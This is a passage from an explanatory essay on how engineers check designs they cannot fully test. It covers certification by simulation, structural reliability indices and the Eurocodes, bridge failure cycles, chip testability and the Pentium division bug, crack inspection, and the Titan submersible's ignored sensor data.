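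The target is still useful because it forces designers to provide backups and look for shared causes, and the ban on single faults applies even when a calculated probability is too optimistic. But a fault tree is an argument based only partly on measurements, and its conclusion is no more reliable than the assumption that its branches fail independently.

### Replacing flight tests with simulation

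Much of the evidence for an airframe's strength already comes from analysis, which tests then check. Supporters of certification by analysis want to extend this approach, especially to flight tests.

Regulators already accept certification by analysis for some small changes. Bekemeyer and colleagues note that manufacturers have certified large antenna installations this way since the early 2000s, including on the Airbus A330-200 and the Boeing 737-8. The FAA and EASA accept airflow simulations to show that a new antenna cover doesn't cause unacceptable vibration. This is a favourable case because the aircraft has already flown, and engineers have to predict only the effect of adding a modest bump.

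EASA decides case by case how far to extend this. Its structures specialist Willem Doeland told Button that the need for tests grows as a design moves away from what the agency is comfortable with. EASA lacks the knowledge and staff to examine every piece of software. Doeland expects users to have found most problems in widely used software, and worries more about programs that only one company uses. But widely used software may still have errors in options that few people choose.

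Airflow is hardest to simulate near a stall, when air stops following the surface of the wing. Alonso says the usual simulations, which average out turbulence, can differ by 10 to 15 per cent from more detailed ones in the maximum lift they predict. Lift rises with the square of speed, so a 10 per cent error in maximum lift moves the predicted stall speed by about 5 per cent. Part 25 requires the stall warning to begin at least 5 per cent above the stall speed, or 5 knots if that is more, so an error of this size could use up the entire margin. The more detailed simulations need far more computing power, and extreme manoeuvres can require a supercomputer with 10,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

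Regulators would also need to know how large the error might be. For their practice problem, Bekemeyer and colleagues list 21 sources of uncertainty and ask participants to account for ten. One source is that engineers measure a simulation's error for airflow over a simple bump, then have to estimate the error for a bump on an aircraft. The list leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of and rare events such as bird strikes, which safety factors usually cover and physical tests may address. The problem's strength calculation is an academic exercise, since regulators have already approved methods for antennas, whose critical loads usually come from things like bird strikes and vibration. Good results in January 2027 would therefore be better evidence about methods for handling uncertainty than about whether simulation can replace a stall test.

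In *Development Strategies for Uncertainty Quantification to Enable Aircraft Certification by Analysis*, Schaefer, Brekemeyer and colleagues (2024) expect wider use between 2040 and 2050 if the industry overcomes these and other obstacles. Rob Gregg, Boeing's chief aerodynamicist for commercial aircraft, told Button that simulation could eventually replace half the conditions pilots now fly in certification tests.

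Flight tests are dangerous as well as slow. In April 2011, a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed in New Mexico while its crew was practising a take-off with one engine at idle. A wing stalled just after the aircraft left the ground, and all four people on board died. Investigators found that Gulfstream had not validated its planned take-off speeds with a simulation or other physics-based analysis, which could have shown that the pilot couldn't climb away safely at the target speed. Even when simulation doesn't replace flight tests, running it beforehand can show which tests are too dangerous to fly.

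## Structural codes and safety factors

An aircraft maker can break a complete airframe to measure its strength, but nobody builds a second office block for that purpose. Structural engineers rely on calculation more than most other engineers because their projects are large and usually one of a kind, according to *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a retrospective from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They also can't predict what a building will go through in fifty years, so building codes let them compare its calculated strength with a short list of prescribed loads instead.

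### What the code's writers decide in advance

To check a structure from scratch, an engineer would have to list every way it could fail, decide how unlikely each failure should be, and compare the design with that list. For an ordinary building, the committee that wrote the code has already made the list and set the safety levels. Bruce Ellingwood and three colleagues described this division of labour in a 1980 National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) report, and warned that the designer of an unusual structure may have to do all of the work.

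Engineers call the listed failure modes limit states. Ultimate limit states involve collapse, for example by breaking, buckling or overturning. Serviceability limit states, such as sagging, cracking and shaking, make a building unpleasant or useless without bringing it down. A limit on sag would rule out the timber beam that cracks its plaster ceiling, even if the client never mentioned the ceiling.

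In the American format, the check for each ultimate limit state is

*φR* ≥ *γ*₁*Q*₁ + *γ*₂*Q*₂ + …

Here *R* is the calculated strength, and each *Q* is the effect of one load, such as the weight of the floor or the people on it. The load factors *γ* are usually above 1, and the resistance factor *φ* is below 1. European engineers call such numbers partial factors, because each covers part of the uncertainty. For a floor, the 1980 report proposed multiplying the permanent weight by 1.2 and the load from occupants by 1.6.

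The designer looks up the loads instead of forecasting them. For wind and snow, the American standard used a level with a 2 per cent chance of being exceeded in any one year. If the years are independent, the chance of exceeding it in 50 years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. Most buildings that stand that long will therefore meet a higher load than the one in the table, which is one reason the designer multiplies it by a load factor. To check for wind, the designer multiplies the wind load by 1.3 but counts only half the tabulated load from occupants, because the worst storm is unlikely to arrive on the day the building is fullest.

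The strength formulas come from mechanics and from tests. For a common type of steel beam, Ellingwood and colleagues found that the strength in tests averaged 1.02 times the prediction, with a standard deviation of 6 per cent. The steel was on average 5 per cent stronger than specified, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and the dimensions were right on average, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent. Multiplying the averages gives an average real strength of 1.07 times the calculated one, and taking the square root of the sum of the squared deviations gives a standard deviation of about 13 per cent. Concrete beams without steel stirrups (loops that hold the concrete together) averaged only 0.93 times their calculated shear strength, with a standard deviation of 21 per cent, so they need a lower resistance factor.

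Codes also limit the future conditions they have to cover. *Scope of FprEN 1990*, from the Italian standards body UNI, lists the assumptions behind the European codes: qualified people design the structure, skilled people build it under supervision, and the owner maintains it and uses it as the designer assumed. If the owner of an office block fills a floor with bookshelves, the original check no longer covers that floor.

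### From one factor to several

Until the 1960s, codes mostly used a single factor of safety. An engineer calculated the stress under the expected loads and kept it below a fixed fraction of the material's strength. A limit of 60 per cent, for instance, meant a factor of 5/3. According to NIST, nobody knew what risk of failure this implied. The factor was a judgement based on experience, an approach that works well when technology changes slowly.

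Using a single safety factor treats every load as equally uncertain. Suppose two roofs must carry the same snow, but one is heavy concrete and the other is light. Engineers know the weight of the concrete much more accurately than the weight of the snow, so the heavy roof is safer even though both have the same factor.

A single factor can also badly overstate the margin of safety when loads oppose each other. In an example from Ellingwood and colleagues, a structure's own weight presses on its base with 400 pounds per square inch, while the wind pulls one side up with 500. The remaining tension is 100, and the material can take 200, so the factor of safety appears to be 2. But if the wind's pull increases by just 20 per cent, to 600, the tension reaches 200 and the material cracks. They note that engineers have blamed this mistake for the failure of cooling towers at Ferrybridge in England.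 With separate factors, the designer multiplies the weight by 0.9, because it helps, and the wind load by 1.3. The tension is then 650 − 360 = 290, which exceeds 200, so the design fails the check.

### The reliability index

To choose separate factors sensibly, code writers need a common measure of safety. Let a member's strength *R* and the load effect *Q* vary, with means *m*ᵣ and *m*_q and standard deviations *s*ᵣ and *s*_q. The member fails when the margin *R* − *Q* is below zero. The mean margin is *m*ᵣ − *m*_q. If strength and load vary independently, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the margin is √(*s*ᵣ² + *s*_q²). The reliability index is the number of these standard deviations between the mean margin and failure:

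*β* = (*m*ᵣ − *m*_q) / √(*s*ᵣ² + *s*_q²).

If both quantities follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the probability of failure is the area under the bell curve that lies more than *β* standard deviations below its mean.

Suppose the mean strength is 200 and the mean load 100, each with a standard deviation of 20 (invented numbers). The index *β* is then 100/√800, about 3.5, and the probability of failure is about 2 in 10,000. If a weaker material lowers the mean strength by 10 per cent, to 180, the index falls to 2.8 and the probability rises to about 2 in 1,000. *Load and resistance factor design*, a paper on steel structures, gives a rule of thumb that fits this example: each extra unit of the index makes failure very roughly ten times less likely.

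A margin of this size can absorb a moderate error, though with less safety, but not a gross error in the analysis. Suppose the strength is 200 again, but the calculated load effect is only 0.53 of the true one, which is about the size of the error in the analysis of the Sleipner A platform. The true mean load effect is then 100/0.53 = 189, and its standard deviation is 38. The index is 11/43, or about 0.3, and the probability of failure is about 0.4, even though the member was supposed to have twice the strength it needed.

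In principle, the standard deviations should allow for errors in calculation. But Ellingwood and colleagues say engineers often have to estimate such errors from judgement and experience. Such estimates would cover the ordinary inaccuracy of a competent analysis, but not the effect of a serious unnoticed mistake.

The calculated probability of failure also depends on which distributions the engineer assumes for strength and load. If both are lognormal, which means skewed towards high values, instead of normal, an approximate formula from the same report gives an index of ln(200/100)/√(0.1² + 0.2²) = 3.1. The means and standard deviations are unchanged, but the probability of failure is now about 1 in 1,000, five times as high. Engineers can rarely tell from measurements which assumption is right, because the two distributions differ most at extremes that are hardly ever observed. For this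 reason, Ellingwood and colleagues call such probabilities "notional" and recommend using them only for comparison. An index of 3.5 is good evidence that a beam is safer than one with an index of 2.5, provided the engineer calculated both the same way.

### Using existing buildings as the standard

The index measures relative safety, but a committee must still decide how safe is safe enough. Ellingwood and colleagues based their target on buildings that people already accepted. In a process called calibration, they calculated the index for members designed to the codes of the time, then looked for new factors that would give similar values more uniformly.

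The index varied widely under the existing codes. For permanent and occupancy loads, it was about 2.5 for typical steel beams and about 2.8 for concrete beams. Concrete beams with the minimum number of stirrups had an index of only 2.0 in shear, while a brick wall built under inspection had 7.4. When wind was the main load, the index was around 2, and for a steel beam under earthquake loads in Los Angeles it was about 1.5.

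They settled on targets of 3.0 for weight, occupants and snow, 2.5 when wind was included and 1.75 for earthquakes. They then looked for the set of factors that came closest to these targets across many combinations of load. The best factor for permanent weight was about 1.10, but they used 1.2 because they doubted that the profession would accept such a low number.

Taken literally, an index of 1.75 means a failure probability of about 4 per cent over the 50-year period they studied. They suspected that the indices for wind and earthquakes were low partly because the calculation leaves out some of the load shared by walls and neighbouring members. They kept the lower targets because existing structures didn't seem to be having problems, and left it to the profession to justify or raise them.

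This is a sensible way to revise a code, but the evidence for the targets is only as good as the record of the buildings. That record is strong for floors, because millions of them have carried people and furniture for decades. It is much weaker for rare earthquakes, which most buildings have never experienced. Calibration also needs many similar designs that have already proved acceptable. A committee writing a code for rent subsidies would have few schemes to calibrate against, and people would disagree about which had worked.

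The new factors became part of the American load standard in 1982. NIST reports that they stayed essentially unchanged for almost two decades, and that code writers in Canada, Australia, Japan and Europe adopted similar methods.

### The Eurocodes

European engineers use standards called the Eurocodes. The basic one, EN 1990, contains the general rules for partial factors. Its British edition, BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural design* (2002), has annexes on target values for the reliability index and on deriving strength formulas from tests.

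*Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) lists the usual factors. Permanent loads are multiplied by 1.35 and variable ones, such as snow or people, by 1.5. Each material's strength is divided by its own factor, such as 1.3 for timber or 1.5 for concrete. The timber beam that seemed to have twice the strength it needed shows the effect. Suppose the floor's weight makes up 1 of its 5 kilonewtons per metre, and people and furniture the other 4. The factored load is 1.35 × 1 + 1.5 × 4 = 7.35, which raises the stress from 15 to 22 newtons per square millimetre. Suppose also that such timber has an average strength of 30. Because timber varies so much, the code uses the strength that 95 per cent of pieces exceed, which is about 71 per cent of the average, or 21. Dividing by 1.3 leaves 16, which is less than the stress of 22, so the beam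 fails the check and would have to be about 235 millimetres deep instead of 200. A full check would require a still deeper beam, because wood also weakens under loads that last for years.

The target reliability index in the Eurocodes is 3.8 over 50 years, or a notional failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. Köhler and colleagues tested whether the safety factors achieve it in 810 design cases. EN 1990 has three alternative formulas for combining loads, and the average index was 3.74, 3.51 or 3.48 depending on the formula. With the formula that came closest to the target, individual cases ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, or notional failure probabilities from about 8 in 1,000 to 3 in a million, even though all the structures comply with the same code. A European Commission study of 20 countries also found that reliability varied widely, because each country sets some of the numbers itself. In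 some cases it was below the target.

The three formulas have been in use for about 20 years, and Köhler and colleagues know of no evidence that any of them has led to more failures. They see the unevenness mainly as waste, since some structures contain far more material than the target requires. When they replaced the single factor of 1.5 with separate factors for wind, snow and occupants and recalculated the factors, the standard deviation of the index fell from 0.46 to 0.24. The factor for snow rose to 2.35, and the one for permanent loads fell to 1.19.

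A second generation of the Eurocodes is now replacing the first. The deadline for sending the final texts to national standards bodies was 30 March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Second generation Eurocodes*. CEN/TC 250, the committee in charge, set 30 September 2027 as the latest date for publication and 30 March 2028 for withdrawing the first generation. Until then, BSI says, the first generation remains the applicable standard in the UK unless the relevant authority specifies otherwise. Ireland's standards body plans to publish the whole new set together by the end of March 2027 (NSAI, 2026). The new texts add rules for assessing and reusing existing structures, according to the European Commission's *Second generation of the Eurocodes*.

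### When designs outgrow the code

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in the wind in 1940, although investigators concluded that its design followed the accepted practice of the day. Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* recounts that its designer, Leon Moisseiff, wanted a slender bridge. Its length was 72 times its width, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge in New York, and its deck weighed less than 9 tonnes per metre, compared with about 46 for the New York bridge.

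When the Tacoma Narrows Bridge was designed, engineers checked bridges for wind as a steady sideways push, but the wind set the deck moving, and the bridge failed in 1940. The Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* summarises the official board's 1941 findings that the bridge was excessively flexible, that its solid deck and side girders acted like a wing, and that engineers understood these forces so poorly that they needed to test models in wind tunnels. According to the investigation report quoted in STRUCTURE magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*, twisting movements tended to grow in high winds once they had started. A larger safety factor on the steady push would have helped little, because if the wind adds more energy in each swing than friction removes, the movement keeps growing, and a stronger part may only break later.

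John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, already understood by the 1850s that a suspension bridge needs a stiff deck, partly because wind had destroyed flexible ones. He and his contemporaries added stiffening trusses and extra stays. These worked so well that later designers stopped thinking about the problem and gradually left them out. There were also warnings, since wind had already caused movement in several other suspension bridges. Engineers rebuilt the Tacoma bridge with stiffening trusses.

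Something similar happened with box girders, the hollow beams of thin welded steel plate that became popular for bridges in the 1960s. Bridges that collapsed around 1970 included the Milford Haven Bridge in Wales and the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne. A thin plate under compression can buckle sideways, like a plastic ruler pressed at its ends, well before the steel reaches its full strength. It buckles under a smaller load if it is already slightly bent or if welding has left stresses locked inside it. Brady attributes the collapses to these imperfections.

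In both cases the code or customary method had worked for earlier, stockier bridges. Those bridges also had deck movement and small dents, but these had little effect. They became decisive as bridges became longer and thinner, and designers could not tell from the calculation when that had happened.

### A collapse every thirty years?

In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker argued that this pattern recurs. They studied 143 accidents and picked out five types of bridge that failed after a period of success:

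| Year | Bridge | What had become important |
|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Sideways twisting of cast-iron beams |
| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Wind load, among other factors |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Buckling of members in compression |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Movement in the wind |
| About 1970 | Milford Haven and West Gate | Buckling of thin plates |

Sibly and Walker concluded, as quoted by Brady, that such accidents came from "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". Designers forgot why a method worked and what its limits were, and kept extending it until a structure failed. Sibly and Walker also noticed that the failures were about thirty years apart, and suggested that this is long enough for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next.

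The gaps are 32, 28, 33 and about 30 years. If the first and last dates were fixed and the other three fell at random between them, the chance that every gap would be at least 28 years is (11/123)³, or about 7 in 10,000. This would be strong evidence against coincidence if nobody had chosen the five cases, but there are more than 460 million ways to pick five accidents out of 143. Sibly and Walker didn't search these combinations for a regular pattern, but they did have to decide which collapses counted. They offered the timing as a point for discussion, not a serious finding.

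The explanation also fits the dates poorly. Forgetfulness might explain why one type of bridge fails a generation after engineers worked out its principles, but not why the failures moved from cantilever bridges to suspension bridges to box girders. About ninety years passed between Roebling's understanding of stiff decks and the collapse at Tacoma Narrows, which is much longer than a generation.

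A better test of the cycle is a forecast made from it. The engineer Henry Petroski recalls in American Scientist that he used it to predict a dramatic bridge failure around 2000. Engineers thought cable-stayed bridges were the most likely to fail, because their spans were growing and some had already vibrated unexpectedly. None collapsed, and Petroski instead counted as the predicted failure two footbridges that swayed when people walked on them, the Passerelle Solferino in Paris in 1999 and the Millennium Bridge in London in 2000. AISC (2006), a steel industry body, explains that designers had assumed walkers push only downwards, when they also push sideways.

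The footbridges fit the idea of a neglected effect very well, but they match the forecast poorly, because it was for a dramatic failure and neither bridge fell down. Petroski also excluded the Minneapolis highway bridge that collapsed in 2007, because its connecting plates were simply too small. Excluding it is consistent with the theory, but thirty-year intervals are easy to find if people can decide after the event which failures count. Petroski now considers cable-stayed bridges a candidate for 2030, though one more date would be little evidence for or against the theory.

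The claim about stretched designs does not depend on the timing, and it has better evidence, because investigators found a physical cause in each case. But the five cases cannot show how often stretching a design leads to collapse. That would require also counting the designs that engineers stretched without trouble, and there must be a great many.

### What margin costs, and what it leaves uncovered

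A little extra strength can greatly reduce the risk from ordinary variation. In the example with a mean strength of 200, raising the mean by 14 per cent, to 228, would increase the index from 3.5 to 4.5 and cut the notional probability of failure from 2 in 10,000 to about 3 in a million. Protecting the member against the gross error in the load would take far more strength. To restore an index of 3.5 when the true load effect is 189, the mean strength would have to be about 340, or 70 per cent above the original 200.

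If a code committee required every structure to have enough extra material to cover an analysis that was wrong by half, every sound design would cost more to guard against a mistake that few designs contain. The extra material also adds weight, and in a long bridge or a heavy roof much of the strength goes into carrying the structure itself. Weight matters even more in aircraft, so their safety factor is lower, at 1.5. Having someone else repeat the analysis is usually cheaper than adding the material.

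Spending more money can't protect against an unlisted failure mode in the same way, because each safety factor applies to a particular comparison of strength with load. A designer could have doubled the Millennium Bridge's strength under the downward weight of a crowd without learning anything about sideways swaying. If a failure mode isn't listed, the designer has no load to multiply and no strength to reduce. The reliability index also leaves out unlisted modes, so a bridge can have an excellent index and still be about to fail.

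Generous safety margins sometimes protect, by accident, against failures that the code doesn't list. Ellingwood and colleagues note that structures designed to the low stresses once allowed seldom had trouble with sagging or vibration, even though few engineers checked for them. Stronger steel and concrete, and lighter structures, made separate checks necessary. The heavy decks of older suspension bridges probably gave similar protection against wind. An engineer who removes material because a design passes every listed check with strength to spare may therefore be removing its only protection against an unlisted failure.

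## Designing systems so that faults can be seen

A building code can list rot as a failure mode and still not help the owner of a timber floor whose beams are rotting inside the wall. The beam ends sit in masonry behind plaster, so nobody can look at them or probe them. Even if the design is correct and has plenty of margin, nobody can tell whether the beams are still as strong as the engineer assumed.

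Chips have the same problem in an extreme form. A processor contains millions or billions of transistors, but a tester can reach them only through the chip's pins, a few thousand at most. In the lecture notes *Introduction to Test*, Pan defines controllability as how easily a node inside the chip can be forced to 0 or 1 from the inputs, and observability as how easily a node's value can be found by watching the output pins.

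### One fault in a small circuit

A speck of dust in the factory can join two wires on a chip or leave a gap in one. The electrical effects can be complicated, so test engineers usually assume a simpler fault, called a stuck-at fault, in which one node stays at 0 or 1 whatever the rest of the circuit does. Pan admits that this assumption is not quite true but says it works well in practice.

Suppose a circuit's output is (*a* AND *b*) OR *c*. The AND gate gives 1 only if *a* and *b* are both 1, and the OR gate gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. If the AND gate's output is stuck at 0, the fault makes no difference when that output should be 0 anyway, so the tester must set *a* and *b* to 1. The error must also reach the circuit's output. If *c* is 1, the circuit gives 1 whatever the AND gate does, so *c* must be 0. With these inputs, a good chip gives 1 and the faulty one gives 0.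 None of the other seven combinations of inputs would reveal the fault.

The circuit has five nodes (the three inputs, the AND gate's output and the final output), and each can stick at 0 or at 1. The four tests 110, 010, 100 and 001 (digits in the order *a*, *b*, *c*) catch all ten faults. Trying every input combination would take only eight tests. But Chang, Huang and colleagues calculate in a university lecture that a circuit with 50 inputs has about 10¹⁵ combinations, which would take 3.57 years to try at ten million a second. The number of stuck-at faults grows only in proportion to the number of nodes, and one test usually catches many of them.

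Engineers call the share of listed faults that their tests detect the fault coverage. The textbook slides *Design for Testability* (2008) give 98.5 per cent as the level needed for world-class quality. If a share *Y* of the chips leave the production line without defects, the tests cover a share *T* of the possible faults, and faults occur independently, then the share of defective chips among those that pass is

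1 − *Y*^(1 − *T*).

If 90 per cent of chips are sound and tests cover 90 per cent of possible faults, about 10,000 of every million chips sold will be defective, which matches the figure Chang and colleagues give. At 98.5 per cent coverage, about 1,600 will still be defective.

Coverage also counts only the faults on the list. In another lecture, Pandey says that tests for single stuck-at faults largely catch joined wires and several other defects, but that faults that only delay a signal need special tests.

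Some faults don't show at the output whatever inputs the tester applies. If two identical AND gates both feed the OR gate and the output of one sticks at 0, the other still supplies the right value. Backups hide faults because they are meant to keep the output correct when a part fails. The earlier calculation for three aircraft control channels, each failing about once in 1,000 hours, assumed that all three were working at take-off. If two of them are spares that nobody tests separately, each has a 63 per cent chance of having failed after 1,000 hours. Engineers who add a backup therefore need a way to test it on its own.

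### Getting at stored values

The output of the small circuit depends only on its present inputs. Most chips also store values in flip-flops, which hold one bit each, so their outputs depend on earlier inputs too. Suppose *c* comes from a 40-bit counter that outputs 1 until it reaches its maximum. To set *c* to 0 for a single test, the tester would have to run the counter through about 1.1 trillion steps, which would take about 30 hours at ten million steps a second.

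Scan design solves this by adding a switch in front of each flip-flop. In normal operation, a flip-flop takes its value from the surrounding circuit. In test mode, it takes the value of the flip-flop next to it, so the flip-flops form a chain that bits can move along. The tester feeds in the chosen bits one at a time, then switches to normal operation for one tick so that the circuit responds to them. It then switches back to test mode and moves the results out while the bits for the next test go in. Setting the counter now takes 40 steps instead of 1.1 trillion. A NASA guide to chips for spacecraft describes the aim as "total or near total controllability and observability", and the tester can set and read every flip-flop almost as if it were a pin.

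Obien's *Studies on F-Scan* lists extra chip area and longer testing as drawbacks of scan. With 10,000 flip-flops in one chain, 1,000 tests need about ten million steps, which take a second at the same speed, a long time for a factory that makes millions of chips. Designers can split the chain into 100 shorter ones that fill at the same time, cutting the time to a hundredth of a second. Scan can also put a chip into states it would never reach in normal use, so the factory may throw away some chips for faults that would never have affected a customer.

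Built-in self-test puts the tester on the chip. One small circuit generates test patterns, usually close to random, and another condenses all the responses into a short number that the chip compares with the correct one. If the number has 32 bits, a wrong set of responses has about one chance in 4 billion of producing the correct number. The chip can repeat the test whenever someone switches it on, even years after leaving the factory. But random patterns rarely expose some faults. An AND gate with 20 inputs gives 1 for about one random pattern in a million, so a short self-test would probably miss a fault that left the gate's output stuck at 0.

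Boundary scan applies the same idea to the connections between chips. Each pin has its own flip-flop, so the tester can put a value on an output pin of one chip and read it at an input pin of the next. If the wrong value arrives, a solder joint between them may be broken. NASA notes that the industry standard, IEEE 1149.1, needs only a few extra pins on each chip to test many chips on a board.

### The Pentium divided wrongly as designed

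All these tests compare a chip's answers with those expected from its design, so a chip that reproduces a mistake in the design will pass. In 1994, customers learned that Intel's Pentium processor occasionally got divisions wrong, although the factory had made it as designed. Ken Shirriff traced the mistake by examining the transistors under a microscope (*Intel's $475 million error*, 2024).

The Pentium does long division in base 4. At each step it consults a table of 2,048 entries to choose the next digit *q* of the answer, which can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. If *p* is the remainder so far and *d* the divisor, the next remainder is

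4(*p* − *qd*).

Later digits can compensate for a slightly wrong one, but the mathematician Edelman explains that the remainder *p* must never exceed 8/3 of the divisor *d*. If *p* is 2.6*d*, choosing 2 makes the next remainder 4(2.6*d* − 2*d*) = 2.4*d*, which is within the limit. Choosing 0 makes it 10.4*d*, and the remaining digits can never make up the difference. Five entries in the table were 0 when they should have been 2.

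Only about one random division in 9 billion used one of these entries, because reaching them required an unlikely sequence of remainders. A tester would need to run about 27 billion random divisions, and compare the results with correct answers from another source, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the mistake. Someone who could read the table directly would need to check only 2,048 entries.

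That person would still need the right rule. Shirriff found that the edge of the faulty region closely follows a mathematical boundary, but the wrong one, so anyone who checked the table against the formula that produced it would have found perfect agreement. Intel instead said that a script had left out a few entries when it loaded the table into the chip design. Shirriff doubts this because the 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, form exactly the pattern that the wrong boundary would produce. On either account, the mistake was in the design before the factory made any chips.

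Intel's own testers found the problem in May 1994. In October the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed that three Pentium computers gave the wrong value for 1/824,633,702,441 while an older machine gave the right one. The engineer Tim Coe then worked out the chip's division method and its faulty entries just by studying wrong answers, which is rarely done. Replacing the processors cost Intel $475 million.

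The repair also made the table simpler. Intel corrected the five entries and put 2 in all the unused ones, so there was no longer an edge to get wrong. The new table needed 74 rows of circuitry instead of 112.

### When a sensor cannot reveal the state

Control engineers have an exact test for whether measurements can reveal a system's hidden state. Rudolf Kalman introduced it around 1960. Suppose a car drives along a straight road at constant speed. Its state *x* consists of its position *s* and its velocity *v*. Position changes at the rate *v*, and velocity doesn't change. Engineers write this as

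*x*′ = *Ax*, with a measurement *y* = *Cx*,

where *A* is a matrix that describes the motion and *C* picks out what the sensor measures. One reading gives one equation for the two unknowns. The rate at which the reading changes gives another, *y*′ = *CAx*. For a state with *n* unknowns, the engineer stacks the rows *C*, *CA* and so on up to *CA*ⁿ⁻¹. The readings determine the state exactly when this stack has rank *n*, meaning that it contains *n* independent equations.

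If the sensor measures position, *C* is (1, 0) and *CA* is (0, 1). The rank is 2, so the engineer can work out both position and velocity. If the sensor is a speedometer, *C* is (0, 1) and *CA* is (0, 0), which adds only the equation 0 = 0. The rank is 1, and nobody can find the car's position from the speedometer alone, however long or accurate the record, because two cars a kilometre apart at the same speed would give identical readings.

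Passing Kalman's test doesn't guarantee a useful measurement. If each position reading can be off by 1 metre, two readings a second apart give a velocity that can be off by 2 metres per second. The rank is still 2, but the engineer may need a better sensor or a longer record.

### How often to look for a crack

In an aircraft part, the hidden state may be the length of a crack. Damage-tolerant design assumes that a crack is already there. Engineers then have to make sure that inspectors can find it well before it grows long enough for the part to break under the loads it must still carry.

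Suppose, as an invented example, that inspectors can find a crack once it is 2 millimetres long, that it becomes critical at 32 millimetres, and that its length doubles every 3,000 flights. The crack then takes four doublings, or 12,000 flights, to grow from detectable to critical. Inspecting every 12,000 flights would be unsafe, because a crack that became detectable just after one inspection would be critical by the next. With inspections every 3,000 flights, the same crack would measure about 4, 8 and then 16 millimetres at the next three inspections. If each inspection independently has a 90 per cent chance of finding the crack, the probability that all three miss it is 0.1³, or one in 1,000.

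Independence is doubtful here too, since an inspector with a badly adjusted probe may miss the same crack every time. The result also depends on how fast the crack grows. If it doubles every 1,500 flights, it will measure 8 millimetres at the first inspection and 32 at the second, so inspectors have only one chance to catch it in time. Engineers therefore have to measure how fast cracks grow in the actual material under realistic loads. They can also gain time by choosing an alloy in which cracks grow slowly or by putting an access panel where an inspector needs to look. In the example, a method that finds cracks at 1 millimetre would give inspectors 3,000 more flights in which to find the crack.

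### What the sensors on the Titan recorded

In June 2023, the submersible Titan imploded while descending to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people on board. Its operator, OceanGate, had built the middle of the hull from five glued layers of carbon fibre, each about 25 millimetres thick. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) explains that manufacturers normally use tests and models to decide how often to inspect a vessel. OceanGate had never tested a hull of this construction to the point of failure, so it had no equivalent of the 12,000 flights from which to work out an inspection interval. Its staff also considered ultrasonic inspection impractical on such a large, thick hull.

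The company relied on sensors instead. Eight acoustic sensors listened for breaking fibres, and 16 strain gauges measured how much the hull deformed. According to a former director of engineering, 30 sounds above a set loudness in one dive triggered a yellow warning, and 50 triggered a red one, which meant the pilot was supposed to abandon the dive. The count was reset to zero for every dive.

On 15 July 2022, people heard a loud bang as the Titan came up from its 80th dive. The sensors recorded a burst of sound and a sudden jump in some of the strain readings. On the following dives, the strain at some gauges no longer rose in proportion to depth near the surface, although it still did further down. The NTSB concluded that layers of the hull had probably separated, so that they could move independently near the surface but were pressed together by the water deeper down. The wreckage supports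 this. Investigators found worn material in a gap between layers, so the layers must have been rubbing together before the implosion.

OceanGate had the strain data but plotted strain and depth side by side against time, which made it hard to compare dives. The NTSB plotted strain directly against depth, which made the change visible. Depth determines the load on a hull, and engineers can't judge the hull's response without relating it to that load, so plotting the two together is a standard way to study a material.

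The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* describes a similar analysis. In August 2021, strain at one gauge rose 21 per cent more steeply in the first 300 metres than over the whole dive. Four days after the bang, the difference was 98 per cent. The Canadian investigators would not say that the bang marked the damage, because OceanGate never inspected the hull thoroughly afterwards. The NTSB has better evidence on timing because it compared dives from the same month and found the change only after dive 80.

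The acoustic system never gave the warning that OceanGate expected. The company had set the thresholds using an earlier hull and scale models, all made by different methods, and assumed that the new hull would sound like them as it weakened. OceanGate had some reason to be confident, because in 2020 it had stopped a test on a scale model when the monitoring data showed that the model was about to fail. But in a 2015 test, a dome had failed without any warning from the strain gauges. OceanGate believed that the dome had buckled, and the NTSB thinks that part of the Titan's hull buckled too.

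Three of the eight acoustic sensors registered nothing on any of the 2022 dives for which the NTSB had data, so they may not have been working. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that seven of the 16 strain gauges were faulty before the accident. A failed acoustic sensor gave the same reading as a working one when the hull made no sound, much like a node stuck at 0. Employees sometimes struck the titanium rings at the ends of the hull to see whether the sensors responded. But the cabin lining covered the acoustic sensors and most of the gauges, so nobody could repair them without dismantling the submersible.

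The NTSB concluded that OceanGate should have taken the Titan out of service immediately after dive 80. The U.S. Coast Guard's board, which reported in August 2025, also found that the company should have analysed the data and acted on it in 2022. Even a correct analysis would not have predicted when the hull would fail. The Titan reached the wreck twice more after the bang with no further change in its readings, and the NTSB believes that it suffered more damage, of unknown origin, in the following 11 months. During that time it spent a winter outdoors in freezing weather and was towed about 2,900 nautical miles, but its sensors recorded only during dives. Still, the data was enough to show that the hull had changed, and OceanGate had no tests to show that a changed hull was safe.

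Recording data would therefore have been a check on the hull only if OceanGate had decided in advance, from tests of hulls made the same way, which readings meant that the hull had to be retired.

### The price of access

Someone who cannot judge a design can still follow Christiano's advice about the pile of sand and ask for a design that is easier to check, with parts that a tester can set and read. But they should ask early. Chang and colleagues say 30 years of experience have proved that leaving testing until the design is finished doesn't work.

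Access also adds expense and reduces performance. Georgia Tech's *Testing*, a set of lecture notes, puts testing at 5 to 40 per cent of the cost of manufacturing a chip. The switches for scan take up space and slightly delay the signals that pass through them. In a wing, an inspection hole removes material that would carry load, so designers thicken the edge around it, which adds weight.

The access that engineers use to test a chip can also help a thief steal data from it. If someone switches a bank card's chip into test mode while it is encrypting a message, the scan chain can output the stored bits, which may include the secret key or make it easy to work out. Manufacturers therefore often lock the scan chains or permanently disconnect them before selling the chip. This protects the key but makes it harder for their own engineers to find out why a chip failed in service. One compromise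 is built-in self-test, in which the chip can report only whether it passed, but this tells engineers much less about the fault.

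## The Sleipner A collapse
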